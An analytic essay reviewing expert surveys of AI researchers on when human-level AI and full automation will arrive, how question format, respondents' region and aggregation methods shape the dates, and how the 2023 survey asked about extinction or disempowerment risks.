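The fixed-years format usually gave later dates, though the size of the difference varied a lot. For folding laundry as well as a shop assistant does, the fixed-probabilities half gave a 90% chance within ten years and the fixed-years half gave 55%. For truck drivers, both halves gave a 50% chance at ten years and differed only after that. For a few narrow tasks, the fixed-years format gave earlier dates. For example, the fixed-years half gave transcribing speech a 65% chance within ten years, compared with 50% from the other half.

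Grace and colleagues measured the format's effect on HLMI forecasts with a regression that also accounted for gender, citations, seniority and region. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34 on a logarithmic scale, which means a wait about 29% shorter. This result alone is weak evidence (p = 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05), but the effect appeared again in later surveys. In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away for people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away for the rest.

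Nobody has a good explanation for this. The question "how many years until there is a 50% chance?" implies that the chance will eventually reach 50%, which may discourage skeptics from answering "never". A question that asks for a percentage makes it easy to write 0% or 1%. The years listed may also matter, since a list that stops at 40 could suggest that 40 years is a long time. Neither the 2016 nor the 2019 survey tested these guesses.

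Psychologists who study forecasting had found differences between the two formats, but Grace and colleagues saw no clear guidance on which is more accurate. They gave both equal weight, so the 45 years in the paper's abstract combines the answers of two groups that disagreed. Earlier surveys, including Müller and Bostrom's, had used only fixed probabilities, so they should be compared only with the half of the 2016 sample that had that format. The median for that half was 2057 by the organizers' count, still later than the earlier surveys' dates of 2035 to 2050. AI Impacts found the later date surprising after several years of rapid progress, but less so because the 2016 definition was harder to meet.

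### Where respondents had studied

The largest difference between groups of respondents in 2016 was geographic. Those who took their undergraduate degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. The journal version of the paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2018), adds the group sizes, which were 68 for Asia and 64 for North America. These groups are small, but large enough that a gap of this size is hard to attribute to chance.

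In the regression, respondents with North American degrees predicted a wait almost three times as long as those with Asian degrees, a much bigger effect than the question format had. The organizers used place of study as a stand-in for nationality, and many of those who had studied in Asia had since moved elsewhere.

The two groups' forecasts for the automation of truck driving were within half a year of each other, at just over ten years. The gap was about ten years for surgeons and 64 years for FAOL. The groups therefore seem to differ mostly in how they think about the distant future, where they have the least evidence. Europeans gave the earliest date of the three regions for the automation of AI researchers, so the regions can't be sorted into optimists and pessimists about machines in general.

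Later surveys also found the difference, but it was smaller. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. None of the organizers offers an explanation. The difference means that an aggregate date depends on the mix of nationalities among respondents, so forecasts could become earlier as a conference's share of authors from China grows, even if nobody changes their mind.

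Respondents seem to have been unaware of how much their forecasts differed. More than half of those asked about this in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

### A second survey in 2019

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 survey, ran another with new colleagues in autumn 2019. It is a fairly good check on the first, though not a fully independent one, since it drew on the same two conferences and reused much of the questionnaire. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the organizers contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings and received 524 responses, a rate of 20%. Many respondents skipped the forecasting questions, and the main timeline result is based on 289 respondents.

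The new respondents got a different definition. *Human*-level machine intelligence, which the paper confusingly also shortens to HLMI, exists when machines are collectively able to do more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The organizers made "economically relevant" precise by tying it to O*NET, a database that lists the tasks in current occupations. This target is easier than the 2016 one because machines can fail at almost a tenth of the tasks, need only beat the median worker, and don't have to be cheaper.

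The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. Zhang's team recalculated the 2016 result with their own method of combining curves and got 2058. They concluded that opinion had been stable over the three years.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds because the two surveys asked about different targets. If beliefs had stayed the same, researchers should have given an earlier date for the easier target. Either they became a little more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, or in both years they paid little attention to the definition and answered a vaguer question about human-level AI. The second explanation fits the rest of this section, but the results don't rule out the first.

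To look into this, the organizers also wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and gave them the original definition again. Of the 84 who replied, 49 could be matched with their earlier answers. For these 49, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, though its direction fits the idea of growing pessimism. Each person had the same format both times, and the change looks odd when the two formats are separated.

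| Format | People | Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 27 | Years to a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Fixed probabilities | 27 | Years to a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Fixed probabilities | 27 | Years to a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Fixed years | 22 | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Fixed years | 22 | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Fixed years | 22 | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

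The 27 people who gave years hardly changed their answers, and their median for a 50% chance came slightly closer. The 22 people who gave percentages cut theirs by half or more, even though the 40-year window ended three years later in 2019, which should have raised the chance slightly. The change was statistically significant in the group that gave percentages (p = 0.03) but not in the group that gave years (p = 0.86). Whether researchers had grown more pessimistic therefore depends on which format they were given. With only 22 people in a group, the difference may also be noise.

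The 49 were not typical of the 2016 sample either. Only 14% of those who replied the second time had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply again, so the group best suited to measuring changes of mind leans towards people who expected HLMI late.

The format effect appeared again among the new respondents. The paper gives the fixed-probabilities dates as 57% closer than the fixed-years ones, but this seems to be a slip, because the regression coefficient of −0.570 is on a logarithmic scale and works out at about 43%. The same slip probably affects the difference between researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America, which the paper gives as 49% but is nearer 38% when calculated from the coefficient. Zhang's team asks anyone citing these results to mention that none of them would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. That warning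 is fair for the 2019 figures alone, but the format effect has the same direction in 2016, 2019 and 2023, which is much harder to explain by luck than a single survey's result.

### What share of the work?

In their 2018 conference survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided terms such as HLMI and instead asked what percentage of paid human tasks AI could feasibly take over. The median answer was 21.5% for the present, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Individual answers covered nearly the whole range from none to all, and researchers disagreed even about the present figure, which is in principle a matter of fact.

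They then asked when AI systems would together be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening within 10, 25 and 50 years, respectively. Respondents thus thought that going from 90% to 99% of tasks would take as long as reaching 90%.

This suggests another possible reason why respondents in 2016 gave such different dates for the automation of tasks and occupations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a lawyer, half of whose tasks a machine might do without replacing the lawyer. Even a machine that does 95% of the tasks in every job has not fully automated any job. If some respondents took "every task" to mean nearly every task, but read "all occupations" strictly, they could give dates decades apart without contradicting themselves. This is speculation, but a survey could easily test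 it by asking when machines will be able to do 95%, 99% and 100% of tasks.

The 90% milestone is also close to the one in the 2019 survey, where the wait for a 50% chance was about 41 years, compared with 25 in the 2018 survey. Question format again probably explains part of the difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for years at fixed probabilities, while Zhang's team used both formats. If the 43% effect holds, the 2019 respondents who gave years would have predicted a wait of around 30 years. The samples also differed. Of the 164 people who completed the 2018 survey, 45 came from a conference on human-level AI, and in the regression its attendees expected the hardest milestone in less than half the time others did.

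### Experts and newspaper readers

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) compared researchers' opinions with those of outsiders. In early 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website, who had followed a link from an article about a poker program that beat top players. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which requires machines to be able to do only most professions, not every task.

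| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Jobs at risk within two decades (median, out of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 33 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 37 |

The readers expected HLMI more than twenty years earlier than the experts did and thought more jobs were at risk. Walsh takes this as a sign that the public expects too much too soon. But his readers are a poor sample of the public. They were mostly well educated and fairly well off, and they had just read an article about a machine beating people at poker and how many jobs automation might threaten.

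The dates are also less exact than they look. Respondents chose from a list whose last options were 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between these options, so the medians given as 2061 and 2065 are known only to fall between 2050 and 2075. The dates beyond 2100 depend on what he assumed about people who chose "after 2100".

Walsh describes a March 2016 poll in which Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, to check Müller and Bostrom's results. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The options were so coarse that someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same answer as someone who expected it in 2500, so the results are compatible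 with almost any view of the second half of this century.

Grace and colleagues cite Walsh's result as support for their own and call the two questions almost identical. Walsh's experts gave dates of 2061 and 2065, compared with 2057 in their survey. But in their appendix, they describe their definition as more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which Walsh used. Walsh's experts therefore gave slightly later dates for a much easier milestone. This looks more like another case of respondents overlooking the definition than like two surveys confirming each other.

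The order of Walsh's questions may also have affected the answers. His respondents judged 70 occupations before they dated HLMI. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, who were given the same definition without the occupations, had said 2050, more than a decade earlier than the date Walsh's experts gave. That is what one would expect if thinking about particular jobs leads people to give later dates. But the newspaper readers judged the same jobs and still said 2039, and without a group of readers who skipped the list, we can't tell how it affected their answer.

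## The 2022 and 2023 surveys and how answers become one date

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two later rounds. The aggregate forecast for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, but its 50% year then dropped from 2060 to 2047 in fourteen months. The drop may reflect a large change in researchers' views, but a different mix of respondents or chance could also have caused it. The years themselves come from a calculation that respondents never see.

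### Two rounds, fourteen months apart

For the 2022 round, the organizers took everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and randomly assigned half to another team's survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that they contacted about 4,271 people from their own half and received 738 responses, some partial. In 2023 they kept the whole list and added authors from the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses. The questions and their two formats stayed almost the same.

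| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers (HLMI / FAOL) | 259 / 97 | 461 / 202 | 1,714 / 774 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% year moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, which AI Impacts announced as a drop of "1-5 decades". The 10% year for HLMI moved only two years earlier and was still later than in 2016. Part of the 48-year drop for FAOL reversed a rise between 2016 and 2022, and the 2023 date is 22 years earlier than the 2016 date.

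Some publications give 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. The original report put the wait at 36.6 years and the date at 2059. The same answers later gave a slightly different result because of small changes to the code and better data cleaning, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains in a footnote in its preprint.

The 2022 report describes the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, while the later paper describes the expected date as one year earlier. Both are correct. The wait fell from 45 to 37 years, but six years had passed, so the date hardly changed. A respondent who answers "40 years" in every survey is giving a later date each time, while one who always expects 2060 gives a shorter wait.

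The 2022 report gave no result for FAOL because the organizers had not yet analyzed those answers. They warned that the 2059 figure was probably earlier than an estimate that included those answers would be. The FAOL date of 2164 appeared only with the 2023 results, a year and a half later.

Each respondent also estimated when four narrower tasks would become feasible for AI, which gave about 250 answers per task in 2023. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs would need less than a year to get a machine to do it. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The forecast reached 50% later for the other six, which were replicating a machine-learning paper and working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years each), wiring a new house (17), researching and writing a machine-learning paper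 (19), proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal (22) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27).

Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 got an earlier date in 2023 and 11 got a later one. On average, the dates moved one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that the organizers compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

The organizers also worked out a date indirectly. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would take 25 years to cover the whole distance at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24-year wait for a 50% chance of HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The formula in the paper's appendix seems to count from the year the person started in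 the area, in which case even less time remains. But nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do every task, so the agreement with the HLMI forecast may be a coincidence.

### Did researchers change their minds?

The 2023 survey reached different people, which could also explain the earlier dates. To test this, the organizers split the 2023 sample into people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had published only at the added venues. The two groups' 50% years differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL. The second group made up 42% of the sample, so including it could have moved the HLMI date by a month or two and the FAOL date by perhaps three years.

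The mix of nationalities may also have changed. But the gap in 2023 between respondents who had studied in Asia and the others was 11 years, so even a switch from a sample with nobody educated in Asia to one with everybody educated there couldn't explain all 13 years. A realistic change would account for a year or two.

Respondents were also more likely to finish the survey in 2023 (95%) than in 2022 (73%). If skeptics were more likely than others to finish in 2022, that could have pushed that year's dates later. But 90% of respondents gave usable answers on HLMI or FAOL in both years, so most of the people who dropped out in 2022 had already answered the timeline question.

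The organizers also changed how they treated answers of "never". In 2022 they replaced each one with the longest wait any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. This change can only have made the 2023 dates later, so it can't explain the shift to earlier dates.

To check whether chance could explain the shift between the surveys, the organizers applied Yuen's test to the answers of people who had given a year for a 50% chance. The test drops a share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the averages of the rest. For HLMI, the average wait was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 17 years. For FAOL, it was 37.5 years shorter, with a wider interval of 13 to 62 years. The two questions went to separate random groups, and chance alone would rarely produce either drop (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.005 for FAOL).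 The test uses the raw answers, so the curves that the organizers fit to them can't have caused the shift.

The test covered only the half of each sample that was asked fixed-probabilities questions. The evidence for the other half, which was asked fixed-years questions, is indirect. In 2023 that half put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years from both halves combined in 2022, even though fixed-years questions usually produce later dates.

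The evidence for the narrower tasks is weaker. If each task had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about one time in nine. Yuen's test finds a significant change for seven of the 32 tasks, all towards shorter waits, when one or two would be expected by luck. (A wait also shrinks by about a year just because a year has passed, which helps the smaller changes look real.)

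Five of the seven involve language: writing a best-selling novel, answering questions that have no settled answer, answering open-ended factual questions from the web, transcribing speech, and translating speech in a new language. The forecast for the novel moved most, by six years. The other two are making a video of a scene from a new angle and beating the fastest human runners with a two-legged robot. Forecasts for the computer games, folding laundry, assembling LEGO and driving trucks did not change significantly. This is roughly how we would expect researchers to answer after a year of watching language models improve. A sample that happened to include more optimists would probably have given earlier dates for the games too.

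So most of the HLMI shift was probably a real change of opinion, and better language models were probably a large part of the reason. But two widely publicized open letters about AI safety also appeared in 2023, and governments began to discuss regulation. Nobody asked respondents why they gave the dates they did, so the survey can't distinguish a researcher who was impressed by GPT-4 from one who noticed that respected colleagues were suddenly talking about human-level AI.

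The published comparison between 2022 and 2023 uses two groups of mostly different people. It would have been better to ask the same people twice. In 2022 the organizers wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them their old questions again, but the 2022 report has no results from this panel.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. The organizers first clean these answers. If someone types 2033 when asked for a number of years, they change it to 10. If someone gives an event a 40% chance within 10 years and 30% within 20, they discard the answer, since the chance that something has happened can't fall over time. Some people also seem to have divided 100% among the three dates instead of giving a running total. In 2023 the organizers removed about 8% of the milestone answers for reasons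 like these, nearly half of those answers because they were incomplete.

They then fit a curve to each person's three points to read off a probability for any year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers determine each curve. The shape controls whether it climbs quickly from the start or slowly at first, and the scale stretches it along the time axis. They choose the shape and scale that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

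In the 2023 fixed-probabilities group, the median waits for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one person gave exactly these answers, a gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 17 years would fit them closely. It reaches 10% in year 5, 50% in year 20 and 88% in year 50.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two arbitrary points but usually not three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%. The organizers' measure treats this as an error of about ten percentage points, the same as fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. But the respondent saw a 10% chance that the milestone would take longer than 150 years, and the curve reduces that to 0.02%. Adamczewski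 estimates that more than 15% of the curves fit extremely poorly.

He tried a different measure of error, log loss, which penalizes mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried curves of his own design that always pass through all three points. Neither changed the aggregate forecast much. He doesn't fully understand why, but most of the original fits were acceptable. The mathematics behind his curves is proprietary, which would be a serious drawback if the result depended on them.

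### Averaging the curves

To combine the curves, the organizers average all respondents' probabilities of arrival by each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Equivalently, if you pick a respondent at random and then draw an arrival date at random from that person's curve, there is an even chance that the date falls in or before the headline year.

Suppose three researchers put the 50% point for some milestone 10, 20 and 150 years away, and each has a gamma curve with shape 1, which is an exponential curve and easy to calculate by hand. If the 50% point is m years away, the probability that the milestone arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). The researcher with a 50% point of 20 years therefore gives a 75% chance within 40 years and an 87.5% chance within 60.

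| Years from now | Researcher A (50% at 10 years) | Researcher B (50% at 20 years) | Researcher C (50% at 150 years) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 5% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 9% | 45% |
| 25 | 82% | 58% | 11% | 50% |
| 60 | 98% | 88% | 24% | 70% |
| 150 | over 99% | 99% | 50% | 83% |

The median of the three 50% points is 20 years and their mean is 60, but the averaged curve crosses 50% after about 25 years. It stays close to the median because Researcher C's probability can't go below zero, which limits how far C can pull the average down. If C said "never" instead of 150 years, the crossing would move from year 25 to year 29, while the mean of the three 50% points would become infinite. So it hardly matters whether the organizers count "never" as 100 million years or some other enormous number.

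Averaging the years directly would not give a useful date. In 2023, the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was 457,000 years. About 875 people were in that half of the sample, so four answers of "never" would be enough to produce that mean.

The upper part of the averaged curve depends much more on people like C. The average reaches 80% after 117 years, although A reaches it in 23 years and B in 46. If C said "never", the average would level off at 67%. Optimists have a similar influence at the lower end. The 2023 aggregate gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, but the median respondent reached 10% in 2028 in the fixed-probabilities half and in 2033 in the fixed-years half. The aggregate date is earlier than both because a minority gave high probabilities for the next few years.

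The organizers also draw a band around the averaged curve to show how precisely the survey measures the average. The band was narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger. Researchers agreed with each other no more than before, though readers can easily misinterpret the narrower band as a sign that they did.

### A reanalysis of the 2023 answers

Adamczewski changed several of these steps to see how much they matter. The table compares his preferred analysis of the 2023 data with the organizers' method, which he ran again in new code. (His rerun gives 2110 for FAOL, where the paper has 2116.)

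| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, organizers' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, organizers' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He made two changes that noticeably affect the dates. The first was to take the middle probability for each year instead of the average. In the example above, the middle curve is always Researcher B's, so the 80% point moves from year 117 to year 46. In the real data, the most optimistic respondents no longer raise the curve in the early years and the most skeptical no longer lower it in the later ones, so the middle curve starts below the average, later rises above it, and always looks more confident.

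It isn't clear whether the average or the median is better. The average uses everyone's answer, but it can give a number that hardly anybody believes. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, with the average between them. The median isn't swayed by extreme answers, but when answers form two such clusters, it can jump from one to the other within a few decades. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether he combines probabilities or years.

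He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, a method that some forecasting researchers recommend. It gives more weight to very small probabilities than the ordinary average does. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, it gives about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer forces the combined figure to the same extreme, so he could use the method only after capping the extreme answers. With caps at about 10% and 90%, it roughly reproduced the ordinary average. The organizers' method therefore treats someone who thinks HLMI is practically impossible by a given year much like someone who gives it a 10% chance, although the fixed-probabilities questions ask about 10% and 90%.

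His other important change was to pool the answers about HLMI and FAOL. Because more people had answered about HLMI, he resampled the FAOL answers until both questions had equal weight. He then took the median of all the curves, which reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. When he analyzed the questions separately with his own settings, the 50% years stayed close to the organizers' dates, so almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from pooling.

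The 80% date, by contrast, depends on taking the median. An average of two curves must reach 80% between the years in which they do so separately, here 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL, but Adamczewski's 2103 is earlier than both. In his table, the organizers' method gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2110 and FAOL a 50% chance, so an equally weighted average would be only 65% in that year. "80% by 2103" is therefore much less secure than it sounds, because it rests on the choice he was least confident in.

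Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked on both surveys, announced and recommended Adamczewski's report in a short AI Impacts post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The post has no calculations of its own, so it isn't a second reanalysis. AI Impacts planned to use the new code for later rounds. The old analysis required running notebook steps by hand in an undocumented order, which makes a one-year discrepancy like the one between 2059 and 2060 easier to understand.

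### One date or two

Adamczewski's main argument for pooling is that HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same event, so the two sets of answers measure one belief. He also thinks that people will remember a single number whatever the organizers do, and that two separate dates let readers pick the one they like. In a small sample, the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, six gave only the earlier HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither.

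His best argument would be that the organizers already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ widely, to get the 2047 date. If differences between wordings were a reason to keep answers separate, the organizers would have to drop that date too.

There are also good reasons not to pool the answers. The organizers consider the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable, and respondents may have had different events in mind for the two questions. In that case, 2073 is not an answer to either question. The equal weights are also arbitrary, because they result from the survey having one question about tasks and one about occupations. A second question about occupations would have made the pooled date later even if researchers believed the same things. A reader who sees only 2073 also can't tell how much the wording matters, which is one of the survey's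 most important findings.

Adamczewski acknowledges a deeper version of this objection, that expert opinion on the subject may be undefined or unstable. He replies that useful results require some aggregation and that the separate dates should remain available. Aggregation seems reasonable for a one-line summary, but the separate dates are better for comparing survey rounds because they have not always moved together. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved a year earlier and the FAOL date moved 26 years later.

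He also recommends that any summary show how much respondents disagree. The pooled median is 20% by 2048, but a quarter of the curves give less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. By 2103, the middle half of the curves runs from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from question wording, since the pool mixes people who answered about tasks with people who answered about occupations. But answers to the same question also vary widely. Among those who gave the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median was 50%, about one in seven said 10% or less, and about as many said 95% or more.

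## The 2023 questions about human extinction and other outcomes

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that when AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the organizers had used four wordings for very bad outcomes, all broader than extinction, and nearly every respondent answered two of them.

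### The four wordings

The organizers asked every respondent to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and to say how "positive or negative" they expected its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

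Each respondent also got one of three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question at the end of the questionnaire. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and contain the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control version. The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one. The table shows the results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

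| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" among the five outcomes, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A consistent person can't give the 100-year version a higher probability than the general one, because a catastrophe in the next 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time. But nobody answered both versions. Suppose one researcher believes the chance is 20% within 100 years and 25% overall, and another believes it is 2% within 100 years and 3% overall. If the first is asked the 100-year version and the second the general one, the survey records 20% for the shorter period and 3% for all time, although both people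 are consistent. With hundreds of people in each group, chance differences between the groups mostly cancel out, but they can still move a mean up or down by a percentage point or so.

The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year deadline than without it, but the gap could be chance (p is about 0.09, calculated from the published standard deviations). Both medians were 5%, which is unsurprising because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay the same while opinions shift a little. The deadline may also exclude little of the danger respondents had in mind, since they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the 100 years end in 2123.

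The loss-of-control result is harder to explain away. Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe (somebody could also use AI to design a virus), so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the mean answer to the loss-of-control question was three points higher than the mean answer to the general one. Chance would rarely produce such a gap (p is about 0.007), and the 2022 answers had the same pattern. Respondents probably gave higher estimates because naming a mechanism made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

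The doubled median exaggerates this effect, though. For the general version, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median fell just short of that group and landed on 5%. For the loss-of-control version the share was 51%, and the median jumped to 10%. (The 2024 median of 10% also went with a share of 51%.)

The five-outcome question has the lowest mean, even though it assumes that HLMI exists, which should raise the estimate if it has any effect. The format is a likely reason. Someone who would write 40% in an empty box can leave only 60% for the other four outcomes here, which may make them reconsider. Some respondents may also have counted milder disempowerment as "on balance bad".

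Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These declines do not establish that researchers had become less worried, because the means for the general and loss-of-control versions moved by about one point or less, and in opposite directions. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but 2% in the 2019 survey by Zhang's team.

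### Optimists who allow for disaster

Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and one in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance.

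Altogether, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Optimists who did so made up about 33% of all respondents (48% of 68%). So more than half of the people behind the claim that "most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk" thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and it is inaccurate to present the group as a worried camp.

Other answers were also mixed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify whose concerns or which risks, so a respondent could have been thinking of killer robots from films and still have given extinction a 5% chance. Asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower progress,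 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. Respondents agreed much more about safety research, with 70% wanting society to give it a higher priority. AI Impacts notes that a third wanted it prioritized "much more", over twice the share in 2016.

### Eleven scenarios for the next thirty years

About half of the respondents (1,345) also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. They could choose no, a little, substantial or extreme concern. The table lists the six scenarios for which the paper gives exact figures.

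| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

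The other five scenarios were biased AI systems making injustice worse, a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, AI with the wrong goals reducing people's role in decisions, people spending less time with each other, and people struggling to find meaning once machines do nearly all the work. More than 30% of respondents considered each of them at least a substantial concern, and for one of the five the share was above 50%. Another 115 people added a scenario of their own.

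When the organizers ranked the scenarios by "extreme" concern alone, the catastrophe caused by badly set goals came seventh. This can be consistent with the extinction answers, because someone who is sure that deepfakes will spread and gives extinction a 5% chance can reasonably worry more about deepfakes, particularly over thirty years.

The researchers may not have drawn on much technical knowledge in their ratings. In a YouGov poll from the same year, 85% of 1,000 members of the public were concerned about misleading deepfakes, nearly the same share as among the researchers. A ready-made list of concerns also suggests answers. The O'Donovan survey avoided this problem by letting researchers name their own concerns.

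### The 85% who did not reply

Only 15% of the researchers the organizers reached took part. If those who fear AI were more willing to respond, the survey overstates the field's concern.

The organizers hoped to prevent this with their vague invitation ("the future of AI progress") and a payment of $50 for about 16 minutes of work. But the emails named some of the organizers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says she varied the logos and affiliations in the 2022 invitations, including versions with no logo, and noticed no systematic effect on the response rate. She adds that this was not a careful experiment.

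The organizers compared random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate and people in Asia at 84%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people. She said she ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her.

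She seems to be right about who replies, but it makes little difference to the extinction figures. The median was 5% for respondents from industry and for those from universities. Of all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least twenty years in their field. Respondents who had studied in Asia had a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the overall result.

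Mitchell also objects that the organizers left out AI ethics conferences, such as FAccT and AIES. The numbers therefore reflect the views of researchers who publish technical work, and the survey doesn't show whether including ethics researchers would have raised or lowered the numbers.

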